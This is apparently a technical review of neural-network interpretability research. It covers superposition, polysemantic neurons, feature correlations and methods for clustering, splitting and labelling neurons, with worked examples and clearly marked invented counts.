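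One small network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output, and was trained on a formula with eight clauses of two variables each. Training gave the clause "x₃ and x₁₁" the code {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15} and the clause "x₉ and x₁₃" the code {0, 6, 8, 14}. Neuron 4 responded to four clauses. It also responded to x₃ and x₄ together, although they belong to different clauses and so don't make the formula true.

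The rest of the code separates these cases. When x₃ and x₁₁ are true, their positive weights coincide on six neurons, all of which raise the output. The positive weights of x₃ and x₄ coincide only on neurons 0 and 4, so the push towards "true" is much weaker.

Neurons with negative output weights provide further evidence. Neuron 3 has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so this false pair activates it strongly, which lowers the output. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so the contributions of this true pair largely cancel. Adler and colleagues call such neurons negative witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the formula is false.

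The network has to distinguish a completed clause from variables scattered across several clauses, but its single output doesn't have to show which clause is true. An analyst could often identify the true clause from the active neurons. For instance, both codes listed above include neurons 0 and 6, but only the first includes neuron 4 and only the second includes neuron 14.

Adler and colleagues also recovered formulas from the first-layer weights alone. They paired each input with the input whose weights, in absolute value, correlated most closely with its own. Across ten random formulas for each size of network and training set, this method was nearly perfect whenever the network had learned its formula well. This is strong evidence that the weights have a regular structure, at least for clauses of two variables.

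To test when the codes fail, they trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 four-variable clauses. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 coding neurons on average. This number fell as they added clauses, and errors began when it dropped below about 1.5 to 2. By then there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons.

A counting argument gives a similar limit. With 32 neurons and 32 inputs, about 16 of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, which gives about 256 positive weights. A clause uses four of these at each neuron that codes it, so there is room for about 64 clause-neuron pairs, or two coding neurons for each of 32 clauses. However, 16 neurons with random signs would already give each clause about one coding neuron, since four random signs are all positive one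 time in 16. At the point of failure, the codes were therefore only about twice as common as chance, and with 64 clauses the predicted maximum was no better than chance.

The timing of changes during training suggests that positive codes alone are not enough. In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, these codes were in place by the second pass through the training data, but the error stayed high until the negative witnesses had improved. In Adler and colleagues' typical example of a negative witness, the neuron has weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 for the four variables and a bias of 1. When all four variables are true, the sum is 0 and the neuron outputs 0. If one of the first three is false, the sum is 1 and the neuron lowers the network's output.

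Adler and colleagues do not claim that these networks reached superposition, since errors appeared once there were more clauses than neurons. The 16-neuron example had only eight clauses, so each could have had its own neuron. They suspect that training found overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. In theory, a layer can compute far more than one clause per neuron. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the number of neurons needed to compute m features of this kind grows at least as fast as √(m log m), which is much smaller than m when m is large.

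### Weights that serve no function

Reading a code from weights assumes that the weights serve a purpose, but *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why some may not. If features overlap in two successive layers, the effective connections between them overlap too. Some features then influence others only because their directions are not perpendicular. These interference weights affect the network's behaviour, but they don't reduce its error and may increase it.

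If a network copies five features through two dimensions and training spaces the feature directions evenly, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Each feature then has an effective weight of 1 on its own output and cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each neighbour's output. The task doesn't require any connection between neighbours, but an analyst who found the 0.31 weight might conclude that one feature was evidence for the other.

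Olah and colleagues consider two ways to identify interference weights. One is to compare each effective weight with the weight in an ideal network that has room for every feature, and count the difference as interference. The other is to remove each weight in turn and measure how much the error rises. They also trained two copies of a network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy did not predict those in the other.

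In this simple model, most interference weights were small. Olah and colleagues then put 128 features with a more complicated pattern of connections into 16 dimensions, and the useful and interference weights overlapped in size. A size threshold would therefore discard some useful weights or keep some interference. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

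This problem is mild for the Boolean networks, because each input variable has its own dimension and the analyst knows the correct formula. It would be more serious in a deep network with overlapping features on both sides of a layer, where a weight from a context feature to a shared neuron's readout could look like a gate without helping the network.

### A hundred features in fifty neurons

More recent work has found codes in networks that do compute more functions than they have neurons. An earlier network with 50 neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. But in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced its advantage to a design that accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. The advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

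Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed this flaw and changed the loss function. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. Trained on the average squared error (L²), the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. Trained on the average fourth power of the error (L⁴), it computed all 100 about equally well, and its L⁴ loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the features. Every exponent above 2 that they tried spread the error evenly across the features.

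A smaller case shows why the exponent matters. In a LessWrong post on loss functions for toy models, Linda considers three features in two neurons, with exactly one feature active at a time and a linear readout. The network can represent two features perfectly and ignore the third, which gives an error of 1 on a third of inputs. Or it can arrange the three directions in a triangle, where the best readout returns 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others, so all three errors have size 1/3. The average total squared error is 1/3 in both cases, so training on squared error doesn't favor superposition. With fourth powers, the average total is still 1/3 for the network that ignores a feature, but only 1/27 for the triangle.

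The post checks only a few small cases exactly and has no general proof. Its result doesn't conflict with the codes that Elhage and colleagues found using squared error, because their networks had a ReLU at the output. In the triangle, that ReLU would remove the negative errors, and the readout could then return the full value of the active feature.

The code that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found is regular. Each feature strongly activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features, so one active neuron leaves about 11 candidate features. The 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs, and the codes of the 100 features contain about 1,250 pairs in total, so an average pair belongs to about one code. When only one feature is active, a second active neuron will usually leave one or two candidates, and the remaining neurons can distinguish between them.

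Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the network's own readout uses this code. They moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature with an equally long code. In every pair they tried, the second feature then had the largest output. So the readout identifies a feature by which neurons are active, not by their exact activation strengths. This is stronger evidence than an analyst's successful decoding, but the swap used one feature at a time, so it did not test how well the readout separates features that are active together.

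The trained network limits interference between overlapping codes by scaling down its outputs. It returned about 81 per cent of the correct value when a single feature was active. The readout in the triangle returns 2/3 instead of 1 for the same reason.

The particular neurons used for each feature mattered little, as long as the features' codes had little overlap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from artificial codes, with one weight for the neurons in a feature's code and another for the rest. When they chose codes with little overlap, their best design had a loss 12 per cent higher than the trained network's. Comparable designs without this step had losses 67 to 90 per cent higher. The researchers could not fully explain the trained network's remaining advantage, which depends on small differences among its weights.

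Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same contrast between loss functions across 400 small networks. After training with squared error, interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the lowest average possible for that number of features and neurons. Training with fourth powers brought it almost exactly to that minimum. In the networks trained with squared error, no linear rule with a threshold could guarantee detection of the hardest feature to detect, even when it was the only active feature. With fourth powers, detection remained possible with up to four active features in the narrowest networks and ten in the widest.

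Training only partly explains why the networks' codes come very close to the minimum average interference, because Borobia and colleagues show that random codes do too. The trained codes could handle 42 per cent more active features than untrained ones in the narrowest networks, but only 18 per cent more in the widest.

A network with a different task learned a similar code. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small ReLU network to indicate which few tokens were present from a vocabulary much larger than its hidden dimension. Each token activated its own small set of neurons, and the output for a token depended on whether its whole set was active. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set of items by switching on a few bits for each. A Bloom filter never misses a stored item, but it wrongly reports an absent one if other items have switched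 on all its bits, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) together can look like (1, 1). Gibson presents evidence for this mechanism but does not yet fully explain the trained network.

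## How do correlations between features help or hinder decoding?

Using context to decode a shared neuron works best when the competing features rarely occur together, because the neuron represents them badly when both are present. It also requires a context feature that often occurs with one competitor and seldom with the other, as wheels often occur with car fronts but seldom with cat faces. In most of the toy networks described so far, the features occurred independently. Sparse independent features can share neurons because they seldom coincide, but an independent context feature is equally likely to occur with either competitor, so its likelihood ratio is one.

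The scheme that stores two features as h = a − b shows how much co-occurrence between competitors matters. Its ReLU readouts fail only when both features are present. If each feature is present on a share p of inputs, and both on a share q, then

R² = 1 − q/(p(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, independent features score about 0.89 and features that never occur together score exactly 1. If half of the inputs with a also contain b, the score falls to 0.44. If the two always occur together, the readout does slightly worse than always guessing the average.

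### Correlated features in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested how training arranges correlated and anti-correlated features in small networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them through a ReLU. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero on a given input, though their strengths varied independently. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

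With two anti-correlated pairs in two dimensions, training placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. They never occurred together, so they could not cancel. With two correlated pairs, training placed partners at right angles, so they didn't interfere. Three correlated pairs could not all fit this way. Their six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side, so each partner added to the other's readout instead of reducing it.

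When features were active more often, some partners merged, meaning that the network stored (a + b)/√2 and discarded (a − b)/√2. It kept the pair's combined strength but lost how that strength was divided between a and b, and no readout could recover that division. In the three-pair network, no pair merged when features were active on up to about 5 per cent of inputs, and all three merged at about 25 per cent or more.

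In a larger network that represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so features overlapped mostly with those in the other set. This arrangement would partly help a feature c that distinguishes a from its competitor b. If c usually occurs with a and their directions are perpendicular, a does not interfere with the readout of c. b might interfere, because it belongs to the other set. But if the overlap between b and c is negative, b only pushes the readout of c below zero, and a ReLU sets it to zero.

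All of these results concern directions, not neurons, because the hidden layer had no activation function. When Elhage and colleagues studied ReLU neurons, they went back to using independent features. The other main experiments in this section also concern directions or subspaces. All these experiments show which features tend to overlap after training, but not which would share a ReLU neuron. For instance, giving two features opposite directions would not make one ReLU neuron respond to both.

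Correlations may also make different networks overlap the same features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the correlations in a synthetic classification task. They found adversarial attacks, small changes to the input that cause a wrong answer, on one network and tried them on others. The success rate rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. If trained language models behave similarly, comparing two models will not reliably reveal a polysemantic neuron, because both may have combined the same features.

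### Features that matter at different times

*Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2025 LessWrong post, tested whether features easily share a direction when the loss never depends on both at once, even if both are present. The network had 10 hidden dimensions for 20 independent features, and each input was randomly assigned to one of two contexts, comedy or tragedy. Only errors on features 1 to 10 counted towards the loss in a comedy, and only errors on features 11 to 20 in a tragedy. For example, repetition might matter only in comedies and exclamation marks only in tragedies, although both are equally common in each.

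The networks represented roughly 16 to 18 features, and features overlapped within each group as readily as between groups. Networks trained with fixed importances looked much the same. But setting the irrelevant features themselves to zero made the two groups anti-correlated, and the network then represented all 20 features, with no overlap within either group.

The post explains the difference with two features that share one direction. If the repetition feature has the value r and the exclamation-mark feature has the value e, both readouts return r + e. In a comedy, the error in the readout of e doesn't count toward the loss, but e still corrupts the readout of r.

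A comment on the post points out that the task is equivalent to one with fixed importances. The context was independent of the features, and the network never received it. Write Iᵢ for the importance of feature i in the context where it matters, xᵢ for its value and x′ᵢ for the reconstruction. The average loss is then

Σᵢ ½Iᵢ E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²],

which is the ordinary loss with every importance halved. The two kinds of training therefore had to give similar networks, apart from chance variation.

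The post also argues that conditional importance is in some sense equivalent to anti-correlation. If we replace each feature with two copies, one that can be nonzero only in comedies and one only in tragedies, half of the resulting 40 features never matter and can be dropped. The remaining 20 include "repetition in a comedy" and "exclamation marks in a tragedy", which can never be active together. A network trained on these 20 features represented all of them and reached a lower loss.

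However, any active feature in the rewritten version reveals the context, while the original features carry no information about it. The author conceded in the comments that the network could not have inferred the context from its input. The experiment therefore tests when features can share directions, not whether a network can use context to decode them. To turn r into "repetition in a comedy", a network would need a context feature c and a gate such as ReLU(r + c − 1). The post suggests training a deeper network with a context feature as later work.

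### Groups of mutually exclusive features

Features can be anti-correlated in large groups as well as in pairs. For example, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under" but not both, and the sum of two digits has only one value. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that this mutual exclusiveness could be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. In their ideal case, each feature excludes the others in its group and is independent of features in other groups.

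A toy network with 12 hidden dimensions was trained on two groups of 20 features. On each input, each group had a 75 per cent chance of containing one active feature and otherwise contained none. Feature directions overlapped within each group but were perpendicular between groups, and each group occupied a five-dimensional subspace. The reconstruction left only 5.9 per cent of the variance unexplained.

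Competing features are easy to separate in this ideal arrangement because each group's part of the activation always lies on one of 20 lines. But context features can't help here, because features in the same group are never active together and features in different groups are independent. Context can help only if the groups are somewhat dependent, as they are in real text, where a French word makes it more likely that the next word is French too.

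Huang and Hahn find such subspaces without knowing the features by rotating a model's activations and splitting the coordinates into blocks. They adjust the rotation to bring the activations within each block as close as possible to their nearest neighbours. Points in a block that holds one exclusive group concentrate on a few lines, so they are closer together than points in a block that mixes groups. The method recovered the groups in the toy networks almost perfectly.

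Huang and Hahn's method also found interpretable subspaces in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces of the same layer encoded the current word, the preceding word ("under"), the position in the text and the topic (licences and permission). Huang and Hahn then replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with values from another input and scored how concentrated the effect on the output was, from 0 if it was spread evenly across subspaces to nearly 1 if it came from a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace mainly carried facts learned in training and another carried facts stated in the prompt. Gemma-2-2B had a similar separation.

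These interventions are good evidence that the subspaces separate kinds of information the models use, but weaker evidence that the features form exclusive groups. The method makes the subspaces as independent of each other as it can, which could produce useful subspaces even if the features inside them were not exclusive. Some of the smaller subspaces also had no clear interpretation.

An analyst could still use the subspaces to study a polysemantic neuron. A neuron's input is a weighted sum, so (ignoring any normalisation of the layer) it splits into one contribution from each subspace. If the neuron responds to a particular word and to a particular topic, the contributions would show which one activated it, but they would not distinguish between two words encoded in the same subspace.

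### When interference adds to the signal

In all these examples, co-occurring features are best represented in separate directions. But a feature that often occurs with another is also evidence for it, and a network can use this evidence if their directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) calls this constructive interference.

They studied it with features whose correlations came from real text. They took Wikipedia articles, kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding common function words, and divided the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each word was a feature with the value 1 if it appeared in the block and 0 otherwise. A network with far fewer hidden dimensions than words then learned to reconstruct these values. Its readout of word i was

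ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum over all other words j is the interference and bᵢ is the bias.

Suppose a word's own weight, |wᵢ|², is only 0.3, and its overlap with its usual companion is 0.5. The table compares three possible readouts of the word, with invented frequencies.

| Words present | Share of blocks | Correct value | No overlap | Overlap, no bias | Overlap, bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
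| Word and companion | 8% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Word only | 1% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Companion only | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 87% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.049 |

Without a bias, the overlap cuts the error by more than half. But when the companion occurs without the word, the readout is a false positive of 0.5, which is higher than when the word occurs alone. A bias of −0.5 removes this false positive, but it also cancels the benefit from the companion and makes the word undetectable on its own. The best bias depends on how often the companion occurs alone. If that happened in 20 per cent of blocks instead of 4, the best bias would be about −0.27 and the error would be 0.038, only a little lower than with no overlap.

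Constructive interference raises the readout but doesn't make the word easier to distinguish from its context. With the other words fixed, adding this word can raise the readout by at most 0.3, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. An analyst who knows that the companion is present can subtract its contribution from the unbiased readout and divide by 0.3, which gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.3 = 1 when the word is present and (0.5 − 0.5)/0.3 = 0 when it is absent. But the division also more than triples any noise.

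In a purely linear network, interference from co-active features can exactly supply the part of a feature's signal that its own weights don't reconstruct. If the data vary along no more directions than the hidden layer has dimensions, the best linear network reconstructs every feature perfectly. When features are measured relative to their means, the interference on feature i then equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ. This solution also needs smaller weights, because projecting onto m shared directions requires a total squared weight of only m, while giving each of d features a unit-length weight vector requires about d. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours constructive interference, as does a narrow hidden layer.

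Prieto and colleagues found both strategies in a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. This fits the earlier finding that correlated features lie side by side when the network has too few dimensions to separate them.

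### How much companions help in real text

In the Wikipedia networks, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² above 0.5 on new text. Each word's R² was close to zero when it was the only word in the input. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the blocks that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when similar contexts appeared without "Beatles".

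"Christmas" is more common and had a stronger signal of its own, but its readout reached only 0.2 when it appeared alone. "December" and "day" helped bring it closer to 1. The months were arranged in a circle, so when all of them appeared, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled and did not produce a false positive. "mbar", a unit of air pressure, depended even more on the words around it. Words such as "barometric" improved its reconstruction in every block that contained it, but the network could not reconstruct it in an unusual context.

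Features that overlap in this way can sometimes be read without a ReLU. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions was perpendicular to all the others. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words with a score of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear readout. More than half of the 10,000 words fell in neither group, presumably because the network recovered them too poorly.

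Even poorly recovered words, with R² below 0.3, often had directions close to those of related words and formed clusters by meaning. In a network with 200 hidden dimensions, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate clusters within a larger one for science. A word's direction can therefore be close to those of related words while carrying little information about the word itself. An analyst who used it as a disambiguating feature might mostly be detecting the topic. Correlations can also cause errors when analysts search for directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in toy data that sparse autoencoders with too few active latents mix correlated features.

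Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on a different collection of web text. They also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to output which words had appeared so far. Related words again formed clusters, and the months again formed a circle. But these networks were trained to recall words, so the results don't show how much a model trained to predict text relies on constructive interference.

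Features with neighbouring directions don't always occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities, with no correlation between the cities in a pair. A linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98, so nearby cities had similar coordinates in the network. This arrangement arose because the task required coordinates, not because nearby cities occurred together. To decide whether a neighbouring feature can serve as a contextual cue, one has to check how often the two features are active on the same inputs.

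## How can the disambiguating feature for a given neuron be found?

An analyst has to identify which features share the neuron before counting which features are active together. Researchers have published several methods for this first step, but no published study appears to go on to find a disambiguating feature.

### The steps

1. Collect inputs that activate the neuron, including those that activate it only weakly.
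2. List the competing features, either by clustering these inputs or by ranking the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how much they contribute to the neuron's activation.
3. Label each input with the competing feature it contains. Then score every other feature by how many bits it provides about the label when the neuron is active.
4. Discard candidates that merely restate the label.
5. Fit the smallest rule that separates the competing features, and add a second candidate only if it clearly helps.
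6. Test the rule on held-out inputs, some of them from a different source and some containing both competing features.
7. Change the chosen feature inside the network while holding the shared neuron fixed, and check whether later layers respond as if the other competing feature were present.

Steps 1 and 2 come from published methods, steps 3 to 6 use ordinary statistics, and step 7 is the intervention test described earlier. This report combines them into one procedure, which nobody seems to have tested as a whole on a trained network.

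The cut-off in step 1 should be low. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, kept only inputs that activated a neuron to at least 75 per cent of its maximum. For the earlier neuron with weights of 1 and 0.4, a cut-off that high would exclude every input that contains only the secondary feature.

To rank latents, suppose a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the layer that contains the neuron. The neuron's activation is then approximately

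n ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + constant,

where z₁ is the activation of latent 1 and d₁ is its decoder weight for this neuron. Each product is one latent's contribution. A latent with a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 3 contributes 0.6, more than a latent with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 1. The ranking is only as good as the latents, which have errors of their own.

A sparse autoencoder may yield thousands of candidates for step 3, and some will score well by luck. With 100 inputs and 10,000 useless candidates, the best would typically score about 0.1 bits. With 1,000 inputs, it would score about 0.01 bits. An analyst can measure how high the best score gets by luck by shuffling the labels and scoring all the candidates again.

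### A neuron with invented counts

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 images, of which 600 contain a cat face, 400 contain a car front and none contain both. Without other evidence, the uncertainty about which one an image contains is 0.97 bits, and always guessing "cat" is correct 60 per cent of the time. The counts in this table are invented.

| Candidate feature | Active with cat faces (of 600) | Active with car fronts (of 400) | Information | Correct guesses |
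|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for car fronts | 6 | 392 | 0.86 bits | 99% |
| Wheels | 30 | 340 | 0.53 bits | 91% |
| Road | 60 | 260 | 0.25 bits | 80% |
| Licence plate | 0 | 120 | 0.18 bits | 72% |
| Photograph | 570 | 380 | 0 bits | 60% |

The latent for car fronts has the highest score because it is almost a copy of one competing feature. Someone who only wants to decode the neuron could stop there and subtract the latent's contribution. But the latent doesn't help identify which other features distinguish cats from cars, so step 4 removes it.

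A candidate can also be circular in less obvious ways. It may partly depend on the shared neuron, which the analyst can check by fixing the neuron's activation and recomputing the candidate. The analyst may also have created the labels by clustering the activity of lower-layer units, in which case the units that dominated the clustering will score well by construction. Labels from another source, such as human annotators, avoid this second problem.

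Wheels are the best remaining candidate. Roads have the next highest score, but they may add little once we know whether wheels are present. Suppose the road feature is active on 85 of the 630 images without wheels, 50 with cats and 35 with cars. "Cat" is still the better guess for these images. If "car" is also still the better guess whenever wheels are present, adding roads doesn't change any answer.

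Licence plates score lower than roads, but they might help more. If 20 of the 60 car fronts without wheels have a visible plate, the rule "car if there are wheels or a licence plate" is correct 93 per cent of the time. The extra two points justify a second feature only if the gain holds on new images. These should include cats sitting on cars, which the rule would always label "car", and close-ups with the wheels out of frame.

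### Clustering by what drove the neuron

Several methods for listing competing features use the neuron's separate weighted inputs, which contain information that is lost when they are added. Suppose three lower-layer units contribute (0.8, 0.1, 0) for a cat face and (0, 0.1, 0.8) for a car front. Both sums are 0.9, so the neuron responds equally to both, but the two vectors of weighted inputs are almost perpendicular.

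Foote calls this list of products a neuron embedding. For each neuron in GPT-2 Small, Foote collected up to 100 strongly activating passages from 10,000 web texts, then clustered passages whose embeddings pointed in similar directions. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another had a common behaviour that outnumbered a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading a few top passages would probably have missed the rare one.

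Multiplying by the weights removes information that the neuron ignores. Foote compared neuron embeddings with the layer's raw input, using a distance of 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. The typical distance within a cluster was 0.31 for the raw input and 0.21 for the embeddings, while the distance between clusters was 0.63 for the raw input and 0.73 for the embeddings. The embeddings therefore form tighter, better separated clusters, but this doesn't establish that each cluster corresponds to a single feature.

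Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied a similar idea to image classifiers and added a way to classify new inputs. For neuron k, the contribution of lower-layer unit i is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where A is an activation and the second factor measures how much neuron k's activation changes when unit i's changes slightly. For an active ReLU neuron that reads the lower layer directly, this factor is the weight, so R is the same product that Foote used.

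Dreyer and colleagues computed these contributions for the 100 ImageNet test images that most activated each neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They then grouped each neuron's images with k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a fixed number of cluster centres, and treated each centre as a "virtual neuron". To decode the original neuron on a new image, they computed the contributions for that image and chose the nearest centre. One neuron split into virtual neurons for shaggy dogs and mazes, and another split into virtual neurons for lipstick and boars.

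Dreyer and colleagues tested the clusters by cropping each image to the part relevant to the neuron and comparing the crops using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Crops from the same cluster were more alike, and crops from different clusters less alike, than when they clustered the layer's activations. This held for two to five clusters in all three networks. The results were almost as good as those from clustering the crops with DINOv2, a separate vision model. They also used CLIP to estimate how common polysemanticity was. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons gained noticeably from being split in two.

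Some neurons had three apparent meanings, which two clusters could not separate. For others, many images came from a single class, such as lacewings, and their similarity distorted the clusters. CLIP could also mislead. One neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, found in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs.

The windmill neuron illustrates a broader problem with step 2, which is that separate clusters need not be competing features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, whose triggers share a meaning. For example, a neuron for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while one for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The distinction is subjective, since people may disagree about what counts as a shared meaning.

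Clustering by contributions also hides context. One ResNet neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations also varied with whether the image contained aeroplanes or boats, which made images of the same vegetation look less alike. This variation makes the neuron harder to describe. But if the neuron had a second meaning, the variation might help an analyst tell the two apart, because boats could occur mostly with one of them. A context feature with no weight to the neuron can't appear among the products. The products are therefore suitable for labelling the inputs in step 2, but the search for context in step 3 should also cover the layer's other features.

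### Checking clusters against chance

K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even for a neuron with only one meaning. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) therefore compared real clusters with those expected by chance. They treated each channel in two late stages of ResNet-50 as a neuron. A channel applies the same weights at every position in an image. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and measured how well the patches separated into clusters, how closely the clusters matched class labels, and how clearly each cluster matched one phrase rather than another.

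They shuffled the cluster assignments and recomputed the match with the class labels, which is a sound comparison. To test the separation, they rotated all the points at random, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot break up a cluster. They report that this baseline separated almost perfectly from the real channels, but it is hard to see why, and the separation score deserves little weight.

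Their interventions are more informative. For 10 high-scoring channels, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range, while patches from the channel's other cluster lowered it. The drop is surprising if the channel responds to both concepts. The response may depend on the surrounding image, or the second concept may be a weaker trigger. Either way, the test changed the trigger rather than a disambiguating feature, so it does not replace step 7.

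### Splitting a neuron into new units

PURE classifies each image by its nearest cluster but leaves the network unchanged. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt the network so that each concept had its own channel. They looked for channels in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer that mattered to at least two image classes. For each class, they averaged the contributions from the layer below. If the averages for two classes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, they treated the channel as polysemantic.

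The similarity test is needed because two dog breeds may activate a channel through the same concept. One channel mattered for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two averages had a similarity of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues replaced it with three channels. If s is the input that can't be assigned to either class, p is the input specific to clocks and q is the input specific to cauliflowers, the new channels carry

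s + p, s + q and s.

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives s + p + q, the original channel, so the network's output doesn't change.

Across all the split channels, images of the first class activated the first new channel at 114 per cent of the original activation and the second at −9 per cent. Images of the second class activated them at −21 and 125 per cent. The third new channel stayed close to zero. The method separates the classes well, but it requires class labels and hand-picked thresholds, and it assumes that the two concepts rarely occur together. The test also measured only one class at a time. In principle, both new channels could be active on an image with both concepts, whereas PURE must assign each image to one cluster.

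*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, needs no class labels. It clusters the products of weights and lower-layer activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters and can leave out ambiguous points. It then creates one subunit per cluster and divides the neuron's weights among them. If a lower-layer unit matters much more to some clusters than to the rest, only those clusters' subunits receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

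The subunits always add up to the original neuron's value before its activation function, so the split preserves the network's accuracy. This is not evidence that the split is right, because weights divided at random would also add up to that value.

The evidence for the split comes from other measures. On a DINOv2 model, Bağcı and colleagues scored the similarity of the inputs that activated each unit most strongly. The original neurons scored 36, the best sparse autoencoder 57 and the subunits 65. They also tested how well a one-concept description predicted a unit's activations, including weak ones, across a whole set of images. The score rose from 10 for the original neurons to 34 for the subunits, only just above the best sparse autoencoder's 33.

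They also suppressed subunits in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. To remove a cake from a caption, for example, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, found the subunits that most favoured "yes", and pushed their activations below zero. At a similar rate of target removal, this preserved more of the other objects in the caption than steering the original neurons or the latents of four sparse autoencoders. The intervention shows that the model uses the subunits, but because it acts on the competing features themselves, it doesn't identify which other feature would tell them apart. The subunits can also be active at low or negative values on many inputs, and subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept.

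### Several descriptions for one neuron

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use a language model to label clusters of text excerpts that activate a neuron. For each neuron, they sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent by average activation. A separate model converts the excerpts into vectors, k-means sorts them into five clusters, and the language model labels each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. An earlier method had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. The paper lists several labels for it, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

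To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write 10 texts that fitted it, then compared the neuron's activations on these and 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Best rival method, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
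| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Five useless labels would reach a best score of about 0.61 on average by chance, so the best of five labels has an advantage over a single label. Both best scores exceed 0.61, so at least some labels are informative. But the average score on Llama is close to guessing, which suggests that many of its labels describe something the neuron doesn't respond to. The vectors represent whole excerpts, so a cluster may reflect a topic that has little to do with why the neuron fired. Fixing the number of clusters can also split one meaning into five clusters or merge two meanings into one.

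*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model first drafts a broad explanation of the neuron's strongest inputs. Further steps split the draft into single conditions and group similar ones. The model then rewrites an explanation for each group over about five rounds, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

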